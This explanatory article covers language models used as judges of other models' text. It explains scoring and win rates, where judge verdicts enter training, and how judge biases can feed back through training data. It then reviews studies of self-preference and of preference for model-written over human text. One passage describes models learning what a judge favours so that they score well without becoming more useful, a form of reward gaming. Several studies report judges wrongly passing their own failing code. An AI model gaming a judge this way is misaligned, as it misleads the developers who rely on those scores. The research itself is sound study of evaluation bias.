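# Feedback loops between AI-written content and AI judges

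## How language models came to judge text, and where a loop can close

A language-model judge is a language model used to score a piece of text or pick the better of two. Since 2023, such judges have taken over much of the rating of AI output that people used to do. Developers use them to rank competing chatbots and to filter training data for new models, and some scientists use them to help review papers. Over the same period, language models have come to write much of the text that needs rating. As a result, one model often judges another's text, and that judgment often helps determine what the next model learns.

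When AI models judge AI-written text, their preferences can feed back on themselves. Suppose a judge favours bulleted lists for reasons unrelated to quality. Models that write in lists will then rank higher. If developers train on the answers the judge picked, lists become more common, and a later judge trained on text with more lists may favour them even more. Whether this happens, and how far it goes, depends on how judges work and how people use their verdicts.

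### From a prompt to a win rate

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Turning a model into a judge usually requires only a prompt that contains the material and an instruction to assess it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the prompts used in the study. The prompt for scoring a single answer asks the model to act as an impartial judge, lists qualities to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail), and then gives the user's question and the answer. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a number from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a simple script can extract it. The prompt for comparing two answers contains both, labelled A and B, and the model ends with A, B or a tie.

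Either prompt can also include a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks where the judge may not reliably identify the correct answer. Most judges are given little else. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that standard templates have no place for the policy the judged system was meant to follow or the tools it called. A judge with such a template can only assess how the answer reads next to the question.

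Comparing answers in pairs needs no fixed scale, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 60 models make 1,770. Scoring needs only one verdict per answer, but Zheng and colleagues note that it may miss small differences and that absolute scores are likely to shift when someone replaces the judge model. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates comparison with collecting preference data for training, and scoring with uses that need a calibrated number, such as grading against a rubric.

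A rubric is a written set of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score as a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is the judge's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. For the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", a rubric might give 3 points for naming the cause, 2 for saying what to do instead and 1 for brevity. A correct but long-winded answer with good advice would get 5 out of 6. In *SIGMA* (2026), a method in which a model grades its own answers during training, each criterion goes to the judge in a separate call, and the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets. Other rubrics describe whole levels of quality, from poor to excellent, and the judge picks the description that fits best. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats that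 task as a multiple-choice question, so the order of the options can affect the judge's choice.

To compare two models, an evaluator computes a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which the judge picks a given model's text. For example, models A and B might each answer the same 80 questions. The judge picks A's answer 38 times and B's 22 times, and the other 20 comparisons are ties. A's win rate is 63% if the evaluator excludes ties (38 of 60) and 47.5% if the evaluator includes them in the total (38 of 80). Because the same verdicts can produce win rates almost 16 points apart, a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator treated ties.

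Some errors in AI judges' verdicts are systematic. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as coming first. Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Evaluators correct for position bias by running each comparison twice with the order swapped and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doesn't correct for length bias, because swapping the order doesn't change an answer's length. Length bias can also contribute to a feedback loop in a way that position bias can't, because a model can very easily learn to write longer answers but can't learn to write answers that come first. The same is true of any other trait that a judge favours and a writer can reproduce, including whatever traits cause self-preference, a judge's tendency to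 rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants.

### Why judges replaced human raters

Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". They tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could replace it. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions of a new test, MT-Bench, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, against 50% for chance. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for chance.

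Those numbers did much to justify the practice, but they come from the models and questions of 2023. They are also averages, so an agreement rate of 85% does not show whether the other 15% of verdicts differ at random or lean the same way, such as towards longer answers. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but errors that lean one way do not, and a feedback loop can build on them.

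Using models as judges saves money. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models score the quality of 2,000 answers for $77.81 and estimated that human annotation would cost $5,000 to $7,500. When the raters must be experts, their time is also scarce. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns a training simulator for dental hygienists, describes faculty who could rarely check all the generated data that training requires. The paper proposes a judge that reviews both the training data and the models built on it.

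Many such systems still use human raters, though often in a smaller role. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, first collected expert labels, then revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the experts' well enough. After that, the judge applies the experts' standard without further input from them.

### The stages of training, and where judges enter

A modern language model goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and shifts the model towards the chosen one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, called the reward signal, and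 training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Synthetic data, which is training data that a model produced, can enter at any of these stages.

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 family of models in this sequence and documented the process publicly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two shorter stages on selected text, and then fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data included synthetic examples.

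The previous generation, OLMo 2, was trained on preference data built from an AI judge's scores. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers gathered answers from 20 outside models and from early versions of OLMo 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. A script then averaged the four scores and labelled the top answer "chosen" and a random one of the others "rejected", without any person comparing the answers at this step.

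In reinforcement learning, a judge can supply the reward directly, as in *SIGMA*, but a fixed rule can supply it instead when the task is a mathematics problem with a known result or an instruction such as "use fewer than 100 words". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve "verifier" for checks that offer guarantees and "judge" for those that don't. A rule that only compares numbers can't favor bullet points. Judges are used mostly where no such rule exists, in advice, explanation, summary and conversation, which is also where style and quality are hardest to tell apart.

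Developers usually restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In Shan and Shao's version, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the reference model's. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. The penalty limits drift within one round of training but not the total over many rounds, because the model can drift far in small steps if the developer uses each round's model as the reference for the next.

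Outside training, judges in 2026 score benchmarks and assess search engines. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to label which Bing search results are relevant. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) points out that one kind of model may now help to write a web page, rank it in search results and judge the ranking. Language models also write or edit some of the reviews that scientific conferences use to decide which papers to accept.

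### The four links

A full loop has four links:

1. Writing: a model produces a text.
2. Scoring: a judge rates the text, or picks it over another.
3. Selection: the scores decide what people publish or what goes into a training set.
4. Learning: the next writer, or the next judge, trains on what got through.

A hypothetical example shows how AI writing and AI judging connect. A developer asks a model how to store bread and collects two answers. The first explains in two sentences that starch hardens fastest at fridge temperature, so bread should be kept in a cupboard or frozen. The second gives the same facts in five bullet points, with a heading and a closing line that repeats them. An AI judge gives the short answer 7 and the bulleted one 9, although people who bake would have found them equally useful. The developer's script then labels the bulleted answer "chosen" and the short one "rejected",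 and both go into the preference data.

When the model trains on this pair, it learns nothing about bread, because both answers contain the same facts. They differ only in the heading, the bullets and the repetition, so training makes those more probable. One pair has almost no effect, but fifty thousand pairs with the same stylistic preference can change how the model answers questions about rice or tax. Some users paste the new model's answers into cooking sites, a web crawler collects the pages, and they end up in the pretraining text of a later model. If the developer builds the next judge from that later model, the judge will have trained on more bulleted answers than its predecessor had when it compares answers to the same bread question.

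The chain can break at any point. If the scores only fill a table in a technical report, the loop stops at scoring. If the writer changes but the judge stays the same, the writer moves towards a fixed target and has little more to gain once it gets there. If the judge is retrained too, the target can also move. Dietz and colleagues describe this case in search, where judges label the data that trains a search system and the system's output then trains the next judges. Researchers call the loss of quality or variety after many rounds of training on model output "model collapse". But readers may really find bullets easier to use. The same four links would then improve the writing, and an observer who saw only the judge's scores could not tell whether this had happened.

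Loops also differ in how closely people watch them. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person reviews every change, systems in which an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the results, and closed loops with no human review. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in the second group. The protection an audit gives depends on what the auditors compare the results with, because the same judge's scores will show steady progress even if the results aren't improving.

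### Three effects that are easy to confuse

"The judge is biased" can describe three different situations. In the mildest, the bias is a measurement error that affects only one evaluation. For example, a judge that favors bullet points gives a bulleted answer 9 instead of 7, a model ranks too high on a leaderboard, and someone may buy the wrong product. The models have not changed, so anyone who kept the answers can correct the ranking by scoring them again with a better judge.

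Once the verdicts have been used in training, the judge's error affects the next model. A better judge can still expose the error, but removing it from the model takes more training or a return to an earlier version. The error also becomes harder to detect with the original judge, because a model that has learned what that judge favours will score well with it whether or not its answers have become more useful. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) applies Goodhart's law to this problem, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It predicts that model and human assessments of search engines will agree less as developers build such judges into their systems.

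The error can also reach the human judgments and writing used as the standard. If the developer hires people to check the judge and shows them its scores first to save time, they may accept the scores without examining them, which Dietz and colleagues call the "rubber-stamp effect". If the standard is a collection of human writing, a chatbot may have drafted some of the texts. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) raises this problem for peer review. Published reviews may become training text for later AI reviewers, and reviews under a human name may contain unrecorded AI help.

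This last effect can hide the other two. A leaderboard error or a badly trained model shows up when someone compares it with independent human judgments. If those judgments have moved towards the judge's, the comparison shows close agreement, which looks like proof that the judge works. A useful check therefore needs writing or judgments that people produced without AI, and records good enough to show that they did. Such material is easiest to find from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but old texts and ratings are not enough to answer every question about new models. Collecting new material is as expensive as human evaluation has always been, which is why developers started using AI judges.

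## Do models prefer their own answers?

If a judge scores its own answers too highly, a developer who uses it to choose training data will steer the next model towards the judge's own habits. The 2023 study of GPT-4 as a judge listed this bias alongside position and length bias, and early experiments suggested that it was strong. Later experiments with better controls traced most of it to judges' mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. The remaining bias differs widely between judges, and some underrate their own answers.

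### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 on news summaries. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two collections, all of which already had a human-written summary. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. In one task it chose the better summary, and in another it tried to identify its own.

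All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones, where a general preference for model-written text could also contribute. The study had no human ratings, but the scores allow a rough check for bias. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 picks its own over GPT-4's 55% of the time. If both judges applied the same standard, these figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 125%, so at least one judge is biased towards its own summaries. The real scores added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, though the sum can't show which judge is biased.

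GPT-4 could also pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This suggested that models might favour their own text because they recognise it. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. With examples from 500 articles, both models became more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that falsely carried their name. On the other, the swap had no clear effect, and it had none for Llama 2 on either collection.

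The researchers wrote that a correlation could not prove that recognition causes the preference. The fine-tuning also made models more confident in their pairwise choices, which can push both scores away from 50% together.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a different cause. On their account, judges reward text that they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

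perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5, and if it gives every token 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A model writes by choosing tokens that it considers probable, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

Wataoka and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They measured a judge's bias as its rate of agreement with people who preferred its own answer, minus its rate of agreement with people who preferred the other answer. For GPT-4, these rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, and the gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. Most of the others scored close to zero, and three slightly undervalued their own answers.

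The researchers then sorted answer pairs by the difference in perplexity. Most of the judges they could test favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity, most judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. This fits better with judges preferring familiar text than with judges recognising their own. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the evidence for the cause comes from smaller open models, including later Llama models, and not from GPT-4, which showed the largest bias.

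The two accounts differ in which models a feedback loop would favour. A judge that rewards familiar text would favour any model that writes like it, including models trained on its output, whereas a judge that rewards only text it recognises as its own would favour only itself.

### A strong model may be right

Neither experiment settled how much of the preference was a mistake. Suppose a strong model and a weaker one answer the same 100 questions, and the strong model's answer is better on 80 of them. The strong model then judges all 100 pairs:

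| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| The rival's answer is better | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The judge picked its own answer in 86 of 100 comparisons, while a perfect judge would have picked the same model's answer in 80. The difference of 6 is the 8 undeserved wins it gave itself minus the 2 deserved wins it missed. Of its 86 votes for itself, 78 (91%) were correct. In the 20 cases where its own answer was worse, it still chose that answer 8 times (40%). A researcher can therefore report the judge's self-preference as 86%, 6%, 91% or 40%, depending on what they count.

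In the Chatbot Arena data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs. Wataoka and colleagues' measure does not count it as bias when GPT-4 also chose its own answer in those pairs. But the measure needs human votes, and it can't show why GPT-4 disagreed with people in so many of the other 278 pairs.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in place of human voters. Their verdicts serve as "gold" judgments, and a judge's preference for its own answers counts as bias only where it departs from them. In the example, the figure of 80 would come from this panel. The method works for open-ended tasks such as advice and translation, which have no answer key, but it misses any bias that the panel shares with the judge. If all four models favor bulleted lists, the panel will rate the judge's bulleted answers as better, and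 the shared bias will not show up. The paper reports that a judge's response style and its later training data both affect the measured bias, which gives some support to the familiarity account.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check without a panel. Eleven judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To test for bias, the researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so style could not determine which was better.

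When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this rate harmful self-preference, and it corresponds to the 40% in the example. Stronger models made fewer errors, but they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the rival's was right.

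Even the 40% may have little to do with self-preference. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong probably misunderstands it, so as a judge it may approve anyone's wrong solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. In the example, the judge picked its own answer 8 times out of 20. If it picks the replacement 7 times, only 1 vote in 20, or 5 of the 40 percentage points, can come from self-preference.

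They reran four earlier studies this way, including those of Panickssery and of Chen and Wei, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The abstract can be read as assigning the 89.6% to the results that stayed significant, but the introduction and conclusion support the reading given here.

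In the news summary tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than weaker summaries by other models, the reverse of self-preference. This reversal may not be reliable, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker and each test had fewer than 200 cases. Still, with this control, the experiment that made self-preference well known no longer supports it.

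Other results held up. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 19 points and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B kept one of 23. Qwen2.5-72B also kept an excess of about 20 points in mathematics, though on just 20 cases. Most of the excesses that held up are between 3 and 23 points, and larger models tend to have larger ones.

The baseline can also remove too much. If the replacement answer comes from a model that writes like the judge, the judge may favour both answers for their shared style, and subtracting the baseline hides that preference. This is reasonable for Roytburg and colleagues' purpose, which was to isolate a judge's preference for its own answers, but a preference for a shared style also matters in a feedback loop.

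Yang and colleagues looked only at pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, judging each pair in both orders.

The researchers subtracted a baseline from each judge's self-pick rate, using pairs in which the judge had no answer of its own. An unbiased judge would not necessarily pick itself half the time, because a verdict that changed with the order of the answers did not count as a self-pick. Eight models had a positive bias, nine had a negative one, and three were close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked itself in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 points. Anthropic's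 Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked itself in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points.

Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test of judging skill, which required them to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers by 9 to 31 points, four favoured other models' answers by 12 to 23 points, and three had a bias of less than 5 points either way. This split is hard to explain if models simply favour answers they recognise.

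Two problems with the method complicate these figures. The two scoring models differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin that defined equal quality, so some "equal" pairs were probably unequal. The baseline also doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. Every baseline pair counts in both directions, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. This corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but not for a judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes more of them than its rivals. The 31 points may therefore include a preference for a certain kind of answer, which would affect a feedback loop just as much.

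### Whether a rubric removes the bias

A developer might try to prevent this by giving the judge strict criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges with yes-or-no rubrics. On two benchmarks, a program could check whether each criterion was met. One contained instructions such as "no commas". The other contained programming problems, and the judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass each of a set of tests.

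The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for outputs of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed and only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed. The ratio was about 6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, between 1.7 and 1.8 for two Claude models, and close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models from Google. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

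The figure of 20 overstates how much GPT-5 favoured itself, since its failures are rarer and harder to spot than those of weak models. When the researchers compared it with single models of similar ability, using only tests that both had failed, the ratios fell to between 5 and 12, with wide margins of error. Even these lower ratios do not prove that GPT-5 recognised its own code, because a model that misreads a specification can write the wrong program and then expect it to pass.

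The bias was much smaller with rubrics than when judges compared two answers directly, perhaps because a direct comparison puts the judge's own text next to another model's. But it did not disappear, and it also affected a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. There, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 extra points, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. A majority vote of five judges from different developers cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4.

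Pombal and colleagues also used their data to compare possible causes:

- **Length.** On the programming problems, the average ratio rose from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's outputs to 5.3 for the longest. It rose only from 0.96 to 1.10 on the medical benchmark and showed no steady trend on the simple instructions. Longer outputs may just be harder to check.
- **Perplexity.** If familiarity explained everything, judges would treat equally predictable texts alike. Among the most predictable quarter of programming outputs, the ratio was still about 1.5. On the other two benchmarks it was close to 1, so there was little bias left to explain.
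- **Self-recognition.** When a judge said that it had written a piece of code, and it had, the ratio was 1.9. When it failed to recognise its own code, the ratio was 0.7. The same difference was smaller on the medical benchmark and too small to be sure of on the simple instructions.

The perplexity and recognition tests covered only nine open models, so they excluded GPT-5, the judge with the most bias. The recognition result is the clearest of the three, but the causation could be reversed. A judge may identify a text as its own because the text looks correct to it, and it would pass the text for the same reason.

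### Tests with little or no bias

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) covers ten more recent models. In the raw averages, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored its own outputs 1.09 points higher than those of other models. The gap was 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. xAI's Grok 4.3 and one of the two Qwen models scored their own outputs lower, by 0.67 and 0.90. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the outputs. However, labels naming an output's author did bias the judges' scores.

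*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the opposite in a test on medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even after corrections for position and general leniency. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. A model's answer contains what the model takes to be true and important, so when it later judges several answers by the same standard, it will tend to rate its own highly, whether or not it knows which one it wrote. Outside judges with other beliefs will rank that answer lower. Comparing the model's rankings with theirs counts the model's agreement with itself as self-preference, while a stricter control can exclude it. In the medical test, revealing names had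 a small effect, which also suggests that authorship itself was not what mattered most.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

If recognition causes the bias, disguising the text should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. The researchers kept pairs with one right and one wrong answer and looked at the cases where the judge had given the wrong answer.

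An outside model first replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and altered versions, but the change made the judges somewhat better at rejecting their own errors. Mistral Small chose the correct rival answer 34% of the time, up from 27%, and Kimi K2 did so 32% of the time, up from 29%. The same edits had far less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, so the gain did not come mainly from damage to the text.

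The change helped a little. Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer in about two thirds of these cases, and its ability to recognise its own answers fell by only about one percentage point.

Mahbub and Feng then disguised the answers more fully by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both were in the judge's own style. The bias grew, although it should have disappeared if style were the only cause, and the judge got better at telling which answer was its own. The two answers still differed on what the passage meant, and the judge favored the one that matched its own interpretation.

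A further experiment separated the judge's style from its opinion. The researchers attached the judge's reasoning to the rival's correct option, and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong option. The three stronger models moved towards the correct option when it came with an explanation in their own words. Style and agreement therefore both affect the verdict. Disguising an answer cannot remove the effect of agreement, because a judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct.

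Roytburg and colleagues reran this test and showed that agreement can explain most or all of a model's apparent preference for its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B originally favoured its own wrong answers at a rate of 30%, and Llama 3.1 8B at 34%. Both figures fell below zero after the researchers subtracted the rate at which each model favoured other models' wrong answers. For Llama 4 Scout, the figure fell from 35 points to 6.5.

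Asking the judge to reason before it decides has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after their correction, and self-preference increased in some Qwen models. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort did not reduce the bias of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues had more success by making judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. This cut the bias of four strongly self-preferring models by 31.5% on average.

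### How much remains, and for which judges

On tasks with a right answer, the best estimate of the remaining self-preference is an excess of roughly 3 to 23 points in about half of the combinations of judge and test, with none detectable in the rest. This excess applies only when the judge's own answer is worse. Strong models seldom give the worse answer, so the effect on their overall win rates is smaller than these figures suggest. In the example with 100 questions, an excess of 5 points on 20 losing answers changes one verdict.

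Open-ended requests leave more room for bias, because many pairs of answers are about equally good and a slight preference can decide between them. Six of the 13 competent judges in Yang and colleagues' study favoured their own answers by 9 points or more on such pairs. They were LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 3 Mini and two versions of Qwen3 235B. These figures are less certain than those for tasks with a right answer, because language models decided which answers were equally good.

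A judge's bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models' answers to everyday requests, showed no clear bias on the medical rubrics, and was almost twice as likely to excuse failures in its own code as in unrelated models' code. Gemma 3 27B favoured its own answers by 15 points on everyday requests and hardly at all on code. To know whether a judge is safe to use, a developer would have to test it on the kind of text it will score.

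Mahbub and Feng recommend not letting a model judge its own answers. This prevents self-preference in the strict sense, but the judge may still favour other models' answers that share its style or mistakes. To avoid self-preference, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses judges that never score their own outputs, so any remaining overlap is between models of the same family.

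## Choosing between human and machine descriptions of the same thing

A judge may also favour text by any language model over human text about the same thing. This preference would be harder to avoid than self-preference, because switching judges might not remove it.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for this bias with 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each product already had a sales text written by a person, each paper an abstract, and each film a plot summary from Wikipedia. Five models then wrote their own versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

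For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human text to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, the models received everything except the abstract and had to roughly match the original abstract's length, because their first attempts were two to three times as long. For the films, the models received only the title and year and had to supply the plot from their training data, so their summaries can differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

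The same five models then acted as judges, choosing which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to purchase. The two options were actually the same item, described once by a human and once by a model. Each pair appeared in both orders. Human research assistants faced the same choices for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts, without knowing who had written each description. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the model's description.

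| | GPT-4's text: model judges | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: model judges | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for AI-written text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's preference for the same text. For GPT-4's text, the excess is 53 percentage points on products, 17 on paper abstracts and 12 on film summaries. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human ones, so products are the only case where models and people clearly chose differently.

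The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It used 13 assistants hired through an online job board, with six for each kind of item, and the researchers call it preliminary. The human and model choices were also counted differently. An earlier version, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI AI Bias* (2024), gives the raw numbers for GPT-3.5's product texts: people chose the model's text 94 times and the human text 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. The reported 29% preference for the model's text is 94 out of all 322 choices. It would be 34% without the undecided cases, which the models' win rates leave out. The final paper repeats the 29%, so its gaps between human and model preferences are probably a few points too wide. That hardly matters for products, but it could remove much of the 11-point gap on GPT-3.5's abstracts.

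Position bias, by contrast, can make a judge's preference for model text look weaker than it is. GPT-4 chose whichever film came first 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps either text from gaining an advantage, but it also pulls a strong preference towards 50%. If a judge picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and the model's text in 90% of the rest, its win rate for model text is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

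The journal published a critical letter, Yu's *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025). Yu argued that the judges may react to surface style without recognising AI authorship, that amateur human texts may be less polished, and that a preference for effective writing need not be a prejudice. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that sellers often hire professionals to write product texts and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that style could be the cause, but said a judge still makes a mistake if it treats the style of a description as evidence about the product. They had included human judges to address the question of effectiveness, and those judges disagreed with the models. Both sides wanted a larger human sample.

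### Own text or any model's text

When GPT-4 picks GPT-4's product description over a person's, the reason could be that the text is its own or that a model wrote it. The design can separate the two, because every model judged every model's text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the 21,828 valid choices to rebuild the three tables of win rates, each with five writers and five judges, and split every cell into parts:

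cell = average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model term + remainder

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose writer i's text over the human text. The writer effect aᵢ is high if all judges tend to choose that writer's text, and the judge effect bⱼ is high if that judge tends to choose model text in general. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ measures how much more often a model chooses its own text than those two effects predict.

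Suppose there are two models, A and B. A's text beats the human text 80% of the time when A judges and 78% when B judges. B's text beats it 60% of the time when A judges and 62% when B judges. Both judges favor A's text over the human text much more often than B's, so A's verdicts alone (80% against 60%) would overstate its self-preference. The own-model term is the average win rate when the models judge their own text (71%) minus the average when they judge each other's (69%), or 2 percentage points.

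In the real data, the term was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films. The pooled term was +0.019, or 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Żatuchin also reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a pooled term at least as large. By comparison, the five judges chose GPT-4's product text 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did.

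All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. The model that wrote the text was the judge that chose it most often in only 4 of 15 cases. The judges therefore seem to have similar preferences, and it made little difference whether they had written the text.

A small own-model effect could still exist. The pooled test had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, but it is unreliable for effects below about 3.4 points. For films alone, which gave the largest estimate, the chance was only 42%. The estimate is also an average over five models, so a model that favours its own text can cancel out one that avoids its own, and Yang and colleagues found both kinds. The data were also insufficient to test for family preference, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a developer.

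Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. The result matters to that business because, if models share one taste, a company can write one text that appeals to all of them. The counts behind the result are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A bigger limitation is that none of the five models came out after 2024.

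### When two passages disagree

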